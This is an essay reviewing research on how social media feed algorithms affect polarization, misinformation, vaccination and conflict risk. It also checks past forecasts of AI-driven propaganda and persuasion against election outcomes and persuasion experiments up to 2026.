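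Low average exposure can hide a serious problem, because a few hundred violent people can do great harm. In Germany, the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostile posts about refugees were common, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavy Facebook use. The difference disappeared during local internet outages. Budak and her co-authors accept that such research gives reason for worry, and want platforms to measure exposure among extreme groups, not just average exposure.

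Critics object to hostile posts as well as false ones, since an insult can do damage without containing a factual error. *Social Media and Political Dysfunction* (Haidt and Bail, 2021), a running catalog of research on both sides, lists a study of 2.7 million posts by American news organizations and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing party about twice as often as posts about the author's own party, and each additional word that referred to opponents raised the odds of a share by 67 percent. A feed tuned for sharing will tend to promote such posts. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in 2023 and found hostility toward the other side in 46 percent of the political posts its algorithm chose, compared with 38 percent in a chronological feed.

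### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 presidential election, Facebook let outside academics work with its staff on experiments involving consenting American users. The academics took no money from the company, which could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though fewer uncivil ones on Facebook. None of this measurably changed their political knowledge, their opinions on issues or their dislike of the other party.

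In September 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues disputed the finding about untrustworthy sources in a letter to *Science*, pointing out that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to favor reliable news. They estimated that the change reduced users' views of misinformation by at least 24 percent. It began in early November, so it covered a little over half of the experiment. Guess and his co-authors had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that favored reliable news more than usual. This weakens any claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from unreliable sources. It has less bearing on the absence of political effects, although the normal algorithm might have had effects that this one did not.

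Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested Pariser's fear more directly. They first measured what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw. The median user received 50.4 percent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. Pariser was right that people see far more from their own side, but few see almost nothing else. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

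The researchers then reduced like-minded content from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what a group of users saw. This had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Participants also clicked on and replied to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate, which partly counteracted the change. One reason for the null result may be that explicitly political posts made up only 6.9 percent of the median user's feed.

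A stronger test is to remove the feed altogether. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues, 2024) studied people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero. People who left Facebook knew less general news but may also have believed less misinformation. They may have been slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but that result fell short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

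Smaller deactivation studies have had mixed results. One from 2018 found that Americans who left Facebook became less divided on policy but no less hostile to the other party. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left came to think worse of other ethnic groups, perhaps because Facebook had been one of the few places where they met members of those groups. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* covers the French election of 2022 and combines several such experiments. On average, leaving Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations but cost people some knowledge of the news.

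### Later experiments on X and other platforms

Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that companies rarely cooperate with outside experiments. Several teams have now found ways to run experiments without the companies' help.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025), participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. It classed posts with at least four of these features as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts down for one group and added more of them for another.

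After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. They measured the effect only a day after the experiment ended, so it may have faded quickly.

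The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people, but it doesn't show that X's algorithm favors such posts. Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Politics made up about a third of what these users saw, because the researchers had screened out people whose feeds had little political content. Most Facebook users see far less political content, which may explain why changes to Facebook's feed did so little.

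In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use one or the other for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of views on policy and current events. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who already used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these opinions.

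The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed posts from news organizations 58 percent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27 percent more often. New users of the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Nearly everyone in the 2020 experiments had used ranked feeds for years, so those experiments could only test what happens when the ranking stops. If ranking influences people early and the effect persists, the experiments would not have detected it.

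This finding depends on about 1,200 of the 4,965 participants, the minority who had chosen the chronological feed and who may react to an algorithm differently from other people. The effect also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and switching feeds in either direction didn't change how much people disliked the other party. A shift to the right is not in itself more harmful than a shift to the left, but anyone concerned with global risk has reason to notice that one company's software changed opinions about a war involving a nuclear-armed state.

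The longest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months around the 2024 election. It used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and a second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value. A fourth showed politicians and groups taking positions their opponents would not expect, and the last added news from 95 reliable sources.

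Together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt cooler toward their own party. Support for political violence did not fall measurably, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

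The evidence for the change in feelings is not strong. The team tested ten outcomes. If none had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one would appear significant. Many people also dropped out. About 17,000 installed the extension, but the researchers received only 3,739 responses to the final survey. Piccardi's team found a similar result, which makes a false positive less likely.

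The table compares the main experiments by their effect on affective polarization, the dislike of people in the other party.

| Change to the feed | Participants | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first (Facebook, Instagram, 2020) | 23,391; 21,373 | 3 months | None measurable |
| Fewer like-minded sources (Facebook, 2020) | 23,377 | 3 months | None measurable |
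| No account (Facebook, Instagram, 2020) | 19,857; 15,585 | 6 weeks | Close to zero |
| Ranking switched on or off (X, 2023) | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None measurable |
| Fewer hostile posts (X, 2024) | 727 | 1 week | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| More hostile posts (X, 2024) | 529 | 1 week | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
| Five new rankings (Facebook, X, Reddit, 2024–25) | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

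People's feelings changed when researchers altered the tone or quality of posts, but not when they altered the order of posts or the political leaning of the sources. The deactivation result does not fit this pattern well, since people who leave a platform no longer see its hostile posts. But they also stop seeing its friendlier ones, and may find the same arguments elsewhere.

Two other experiments published in 2026 suggest that better rankings are possible. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes one in which a ranking designed to bridge political divides sometimes increased agreement between liberals and conservatives. Another ranking made participants' factual judgments more accurate than engagement-based ranking did. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, researchers gave less weight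 to posts by politically extreme users. Participants then had a more accurate idea of how other people talk about politics, and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### What these experiments cannot detect

A randomized experiment measures the difference between two groups, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out:

measured effect = (effect of own feed + effect on everyone) − effect on everyone = effect of own feed

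Suppose, with invented numbers, that engagement optimization has made every American 6 degrees more hostile by rewarding harsher politicians and more partisan news, and that a person's own feed adds 1 degree. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people will detect the 1 degree but miss the other 6, because the control group is exposed to the same politicians and news.

The European parties' complaints about Facebook's 2018 ranking formula are some evidence of such effects on politicians. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, one Polish party's staff told the company that the formula had led them to increase their share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. That was the party's estimate of its own behavior, and nobody has measured how common such changes were. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would do more good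 if a platform applied them to everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently, but their experiment could not test this.

Short experiments also reveal little about the effects of a decade of use. Nyhan's team could detect changes in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations. If feeds added 0.01 every three months and none of it faded, the team would not detect the change, but it would total 0.4 after ten years. If half of the accumulated effect faded every three months, the total would never exceed 0.02. How quickly the effect fades therefore matters more than its size in any one experiment. The team found no larger effects among people who had used Facebook for longer, but could not test how feeds had affected people before 2020.

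To study whole populations, economists have compared places that got fast mobile internet at different times. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) used surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries and found that approval of governments fell as mobile internet spread, mainly where governments did not censor it. In Europe, populist parties gained votes as it spread. This suggests that the effects on whole populations are larger than those found in the American experiments. But mobile internet includes much more than feeds, and some of the loss of approval was deserved, because people were learning about real corruption.

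Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization had grown fastest among Americans over 65, who used social media least. They later found that affective polarization had fallen in several other rich countries where internet use was also rising. Social media therefore cannot be the main cause of polarization everywhere. It could still have made matters worse in a country with other problems, as Tristan Harris argued.

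Reviews of the research reach different conclusions partly because they cover different harms. Budak and her co-authors cover only false and inflammatory content. Haidt and Bail also include distrust, populism and violence, and concentrate on evidence of harm. They admit they began with a bias toward finding it, and warn readers not to count the studies on each side. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies in 2023. They found that digital media often increased political participation, especially in new democracies, but also tended to go with lower trust and greater polarization, especially in established ones.

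All the ranking experiments described above took place after the companies had responded to the scandals of 2016. Budak and her co-authors acknowledge that the problems may have been worse before Facebook and YouTube made changes. No experiment can now establish what feeds did during the years when existential-risk researchers paid no attention to them.

### Myanmar

Most of the research concerns rich democracies, where people have many other news sources and where the companies do most of their safety work. Budak and colleagues report that only 13 percent of the hours Facebook spent finding and labeling false or misleading content in 2020 went to countries other than the United States. They think the harm may be greater outside rich democracies.

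Facebook was badly prepared in Myanmar. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. United Nations investigators later found more than 10,000 posts containing hate speech on 43 pages linked to the army, and many of those pages hid the link. The army was using Facebook to prepare the public for violence, and it would probably have tried to do the same on a platform without ranking.

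In a 2022 report, Amnesty International argued that Facebook's algorithms had made the hatred worse. It cited an internal company document from 2020 about a video of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had banned. More than 70 percent of the video's views came from automatic suggestions to people who had been watching something else. This is good evidence that the software could spread hatred to people who had not searched for it. But the document dates from three years after the expulsions and doesn't show what the software was promoting in 2017.

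Nobody has measured how much of the violence against the Rohingya would have happened without Facebook. Myanmar's army drove about 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 more in the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed. In its full report of September 2018, the United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". It also asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to real violence.

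The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station calling for the murder of Tutsis with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10 percent of participation in the 1994 genocide to the broadcasts. Researchers could make a similar comparison in Myanmar between areas that phone networks reached early and late, if anyone has good enough records of the killings.

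An atrocity on this scale is far below the field's threshold for a global catastrophe. It matters to the argument because it is the most serious harm that anyone has plausibly connected to feeds, and because no one could have predicted it from American experiments.

### From bad information to a badly handled pandemic

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA* (Loomba et al., 2021) reports a September 2020 survey of about 4,000 people in each country. Three-quarters of them saw five social media posts with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and the rest saw accurate posts. Compared with the second group, the share of people who would "definitely" accept a vaccine fell by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States. These are large effects, but the researchers showed the false posts to people who might never have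 seen them otherwise, and asked about a vaccine that did not yet exist.

The effect on a population also depends on how many people see such posts. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated this effect for the first three months of 2021. The researchers tested headlines on 18,725 people, used the results to predict the effects of about 13,000 links, and multiplied each effect by the number of times Americans had seen the link on Facebook.

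Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points per view. But Facebook's 233 million American users saw them only 8.7 million times in total, or 0.037 times each. The average effect was therefore tiny:

0.037 views × 1.5 points ≈ 0.05 points

Stories that were not flagged but still raised doubts about vaccines lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much as flagged stories did. The most popular was an accurate *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. People saw it nearly 55 million times, more than six times as often as all the flagged posts together. Many readers probably took it to mean that the vaccine was much more dangerous than it was.

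A loss of 2.28 points would mean about 5 million fewer Americans intending to get vaccinated. It would also take a country from 75 percent acceptance to just below the 74 percent needed to stop the disease in the earlier example from spreading. But the estimate assumes that headlines have the same effect in a feed as in an experiment, and that their effects add up. It also covers all vaccine-skeptical links on Facebook, not just the extra views from ranking. The same article would have had many readers in a chronological feed.

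*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) found that heavier use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram did not measurably reduce Americans' accuracy in judging true and false claims. The study followed one group through the 2020 election and another through seven months of the pandemic. Tracking software recorded their use of the platforms, while surveys asked them to judge claims from popular news stories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored about 0.75 on average.

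The two findings are compatible. The test measures whether people can tell true claims from false ones, but the most harmful vaccine stories on Facebook were often true. Someone who believed that a doctor had died after his vaccination would score well on it and might still refuse the vaccine. Li and her co-authors also measured time spent, which shows little about the small group of people who see most of the false content.

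Other research links trust and political division to pandemic outcomes, but not to feeds. In 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and estimated that if people everywhere trusted each other as much as Danes do, there would have been about 40 percent fewer infections worldwide. Standard scores of pandemic preparedness predicted almost nothing. But countries with high trust differ from others in many ways, and the estimate assumes that trust itself caused the difference. Stray's alternative rankings raised participants' trust in other people by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, so feeds can affect trust a little.

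Jacob Wallace and colleagues found that after vaccines became available to all adults, excess deaths in Florida and Ohio were 43 percent higher among registered Republicans than among Democrats. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found more early cases and deaths in counties where Fox News viewers preferred Sean Hannity, who at first played down the virus, to Tucker Carlson, who had warned about it. What people hear can affect how many of them die in a pandemic. Researchers have not worked out how much of this harm came from feeds and how much from politicians, television and older suspicions of government.

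### War and nuclear crises

The evidence on whether feeds raise the risk of war consists of individual incidents. In December 2016 a fake news site reported that Israel's defense minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defense ministry replied, also on Twitter, that the report was fictitious, and nothing more came of it.

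During the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, false videos spread widely on social media, and several Indian television channels wrongly reported that the navy had attacked Karachi. A ceasefire followed on 10 May. Such reports may have made it harder for leaders to back down, but no study has measured this.

Security scholars have also worried that social media gives leaders less time to decide what to do in a crisis. President Kennedy had six days to discuss the Soviet missiles in Cuba before he told the public about them in October 1962. Today, satellite pictures on social media might force a leader to respond within hours. This concern is reasonable, but it is about the speed of public communication, and a chronological feed would cause the same problem. Even the few incidents on record therefore give little support to the idea that feed algorithms in particular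 make nuclear war more likely.

### What each view should concede

No experiment has found the large effects described by people who think the field missed a serious risk. Changes to American feeds moved hostility by a couple of degrees or not at all. Russell's claim that feeds push users to extremes has not held up as a general account, and nothing in the evidence suggests damage that would last for centuries. The case that the field missed a serious risk is stronger on X's effect on political opinions, on Myanmar and on vaccines.

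Researchers published the null results in 2023 and 2024, so nobody can cite them to excuse the field's silence before 2016. The results also don't measure the outcomes that matter most for judging risk factors. A feed could leave party hostility unchanged and still reduce vaccination in an epidemic. On the earlier estimates, feeds would have to raise total existential risk by about 1.2 percent to deserve as much attention as AI safety. The evidence is far from showing such an increase, but it can't rule one out.

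Supporters of epistemic security can point out that their definition fits the vaccine findings better than a narrow concern with falsehoods does, because an accurate story that misleads millions of people is a failure in how a society assesses information. But the remedies they propose are also unproven. In Stray's experiment, adding reliable news to people's feeds, much as Demos wants platforms to do, slightly reduced hostility but didn't measurably improve participants' knowledge of the news. More trust might have saved many lives during COVID-19, but nobody has shown how to produce it on that scale.

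A better study would change the feeds of whole districts and measure what people there do. A platform could randomly give half of 100 districts in a large country a ranking that favored reliable and less hostile posts for two years. Researchers would then compare the two halves on local politicians' posts, newspaper coverage, trust, and behavior that matters in an emergency, such as flu vaccination or evacuation after a flood warning. Because everyone in a district would have the new feed, the comparison would include some of the effects that cancel out in experiments on individuals.

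If vaccination rates varied between districts by 3 percentage points for other reasons, comparing 50 districts with 50 others would reliably detect a difference of about 1.7 points, which is smaller than the 2.28-point effect of vaccine-skeptical stories on Facebook. National politicians and media would still reach both groups, so the study would miss part of their influence. The study would also need public oversight, since most residents could not give individual consent.

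## Forecasts about AI and public opinion, set against what happened

Existential-risk researchers began writing about social media feeds years after outsiders did, but they wrote about AI propaganda early. Their first major report on AI propaganda came out in February 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT. People in and around the field published several more forecasts over the next five years, and enough time has now passed to check most of them.

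### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI. Its 26 authors included staff of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. The paper grew out of an Oxford workshop in February 2017, three months after Trump's election, so the field began to respond to the events of 2016 a year before publication. But the description of the workshop mentions experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and none on propaganda or the media.

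"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its forecast ran until early 2023. It argued that attacks become cheaper when software does work that used to take skilled people, so more groups can carry them out, more often and against more targets. It applied this argument to political surveillance, persuasion and deception. Its scenarios included faked videos of politicians, personalized messages to voters in swing districts, and bots that flood a channel with noise so that people can't find real information. It described the danger as greatest in authoritarian states, but warned that AI might also "undermine the ability of democracies to sustain truthful public debates".

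In one scenario Brundage and colleagues described, someone uses a social media platform's selection algorithm to steer people toward some content and away from the rest. They left out harm that arises without anyone intending an attack, so their scope included a government using a feed algorithm to manipulate citizens but not a company tuning one for clicks.

Matt Chessen, an American diplomat whose work they cited, had already published a report on AI propaganda with the Atlantic Council in September 2017. But they followed five months later, a much shorter gap than the nine years between Pariser's book and the Cambridge report on epistemic security.

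OpenAI acted on a similar worry a year later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages. The model could continue a few lines of text for several paragraphs in the same style. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It therefore released only the smallest of four versions at first, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2018 report, were among those who announced the decision.

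Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a Cornell survey in which people gave news stories by the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the second-smallest version. The full model's stories were therefore only slightly more convincing than those the public had been able to generate since May, when OpenAI released the smaller version.

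### Persuasion and the long-term future

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended giving social media feeds low priority in the autumn of 2020, published a forecast that November. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discussed software that helps someone change other people's minds, including feed algorithms, chatbots, and programs that coach a person through a conversation. He predicted that people's collective ability to reason would get worse, though not drastically. He did not expect the world to be "driven insane by AI-powered memetic warfare". He thought that progress would probably be gradual and slow, and that defenses would improve too.

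Nine months later, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a much darker piece, *What 2026 looks like*, which described the next five years as if they had already happened. He started with 2022, then wrote what he thought would most plausibly follow, one year at a time.

In his forecast for 2024, Russia and others use language models to produce far more propaganda, and fake accounts run by AI boost much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit. Campaigns train models on polls, rewarding them for text that moves readers toward a chosen opinion. Chatbot makers train their products to persuade users to hold "better views". By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Each has its own censorship and propaganda, and most people stay in one. A group of Mormons builds a "Christian Coalition" with its own email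 service, social network and payment system. Many Western governments can no longer act, and people call it a miracle that the United States has avoided civil war.

Kokotajlo expected reality to depart from the story quickly, and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed one from 2021 that had done better.

Beth Barnes, who then worked at OpenAI, gave probabilities. In December 2021 Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, described three systems that a developer might be able to build with about $100 million of extra effort:

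- a highly persuasive avatar that half of people would come to trust more than any other source, even after a warning that it might lie to them (15 percent)
- a companion with as much influence on a person's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner (30 percent)
- an assistant that people trust above their friends and allow to filter their news (30 percent)

The percentages are her estimates of the chance that each would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She thought more direct dangers from AI would matter more after that point. She called the numbers "very made-up".

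Barnes gave good reasons for doubt. People who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly during human evolution, so few simple tricks should be left to find. Political canvassing had small effects, and social media probably did not increase polarization. She thought the limit on persuasion was how much personal attention each target could get. Friends and partners influence people because they spend years together, and a machine might do the same if people spent enough time with it. In the worst case, ideologies that spread aggressively would win out and never lose their followers, which could lead to a lasting authoritarian order. She judged this danger to be about a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

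The last major forecast came out in January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT, although it drew on a workshop from October 2021. Josh Goldstein and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied how language models might change influence operations. They expected costs to fall, new groups and hired propagandists to start running such operations, and text to become more convincing in languages the propagandists spoke badly. They also expected campaigns to become harder to detect, because investigators had often found them by looking for fake accounts that posted identical sentences. They did not estimate how many people such campaigns would persuade.

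### The elections of 2024

Countries with about half the world's population held national elections in 2024, and many people outside the field expected a large number of AI fakes. In January the World Economic Forum's experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years.

AI fakes did appear in that year's major elections, but there were few of them. Researchers at the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security found 16 that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the French and European ones. They found no evidence that AI measurably changed the result of the American presidential election. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

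Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections. In half of them, nobody tried to deceive voters. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to avoid reprisals from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan thought most of the deceptive examples would have been cheap to make without AI.

Some cases were still alarming. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia voted, a fake recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost narrowly, and nobody has shown whether the recording was the reason. In January 2024, a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire Democrats a phone message imitating President Biden's voice and urging them not to vote in the primary. Biden won anyway, and regulators fined the consultant $6 million.

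The most serious dispute over online manipulation that year concerned TikTok's role in Romania's presidential election. In December 2024 the country's constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on the platform for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The reports described networks of accounts and paid influencers, methods people had used since before 2016.

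Meta's figure covers only posts that fact-checkers reviewed, and a count of viral fakes leaves out private messages. The evidence rules out a flood of AI fakes, but it can't show that AI had no effect.

### The midterms of 2026

American campaigns used much more AI two years later. By one count, they and their allies spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated ads before the November 2026 midterms. Nieman Lab reported that this was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. The 2026 spending was still under 2 percent of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had expected to be spent on political advertising in that cycle.

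In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the spending achieved little. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of it and lost badly. If AI had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This comparison is a weak test of the ads' effect, because polls are wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Many of the ads also used AI only to replace stock footage, which saves money but gives voters no new reason to change their minds. The midterms are therefore poor evidence of what a persuasive chatbot can do.

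Text messages are a better test because they allow a conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that use AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. In one campaign Tadepalli cites, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Foreign operations have also failed to find an audience. In May 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on people who used its models for propaganda. None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Some propagandists had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. But investigators are least likely to catch the operations that work best, so these reports may understate what AI propaganda has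 achieved.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

The weak results in elections are surprising because AI is very persuasive in experiments. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment from the 2024 American campaign with more than 2,000 participants. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favored her. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok was the least.

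*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with humans, four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with an AI model or a human who was trying to persuade them, without knowing which. They rated the proposal again after the conversation, which typically took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

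The researchers tried to make the human persuaders as strong as possible. Some came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour.

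| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

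When the researchers made the AI write at the coached debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than they were. It normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People could barely tell which persuaders had told them false things.

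Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found no consistent advantage for the truth. They had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them, and the models could move belief substantially in either direction. When a model had increased belief in a conspiracy, a later correction reversed the increase. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

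AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But attitudes don't predict actions well. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations packed with information, which work best on opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

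When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had disappeared, and so had any effect on donations.

All these experiments paid people to have a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

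Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved them by 21. On a finer measure of attitudes, the gap was smaller but still more than tenfold, at 0.034 standard deviations against 0.36.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an open argument. This fits the count of claims in the debaters' study, because a chatbot that has to wait for a topic to come up and stay inconspicuous can't make 37 claims about it. A chatbot that raised the topic itself might have more effect, but users would be more likely to notice.

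### Why persuasive machines have moved few votes

A campaign has to reach voters, hold their attention, change their minds and make the change last until polling day. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both the cost of getting a message to voters and the chance that voters accept it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning, as Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. This saving is useful to a campaign but much smaller than the drop in the cost of writing messages, because AI does not make people easier to reach.

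The gain for a campaign is roughly

share who respond × share of those persuaded × share of the effect that lasts

A campaign that sent AI text messages to a million voters and got the 1.7 percent response rate from the midterms would have 17,000 conversations. If these worked as well as the ones in the debaters' study, which won over 13 people in 100, the campaign would gain about 2,200 supporters, or 0.22 percent of the voters it targeted. If only people who stayed for an hour counted, it would gain between 220 and 440. About a seventh of the effect in that study lasted for most of a year, and at that rate 30 to 65 of those supporters would remain.

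These assumptions are generous, because people who answer a campaign's text may already agree with it, and a 13-point shift on a policy scale is not the same as 13 more votes in every hundred. Even so, the larger figure is about four times the margin that decided Florida in 2000. Small effects can matter in very close races, whether or not they come from AI.

Opponents can buy the same tools, and if both sides gain 0.22 percent, neither is ahead. One side could still get ahead if it had better models or if a developer let its chatbot argue only for that side, but an ordinary campaign would struggle to stay ahead for long.

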